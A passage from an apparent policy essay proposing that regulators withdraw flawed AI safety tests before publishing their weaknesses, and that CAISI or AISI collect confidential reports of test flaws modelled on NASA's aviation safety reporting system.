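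The deadline would have to work differently from the 90-day deadline in software, where researchers can publish a flaw because customers can then protect themselves. Publishing the weakness of a test that is still in force would mostly help the companies taking it, so the regulator should withdraw the test at the deadline, even if no replacement is ready, and then publish what was wrong with it. It could withhold anything that would help someone build a weapon.

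Who receives the report also matters. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it has learned. NASA cannot punish them, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents get no such protection.

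CAISI or AISI could collect confidential reports about flawed AI tests, as NASA does for aviation safety, since neither can fine a lab. An evaluator could then report that a test its client favours is worthless without the client learning who reported it. This arrangement is best suited to honest mistakes. If a lab knew about the flaw and still used the result to justify a release, confidentiality should protect the person who reported it but not the lab.
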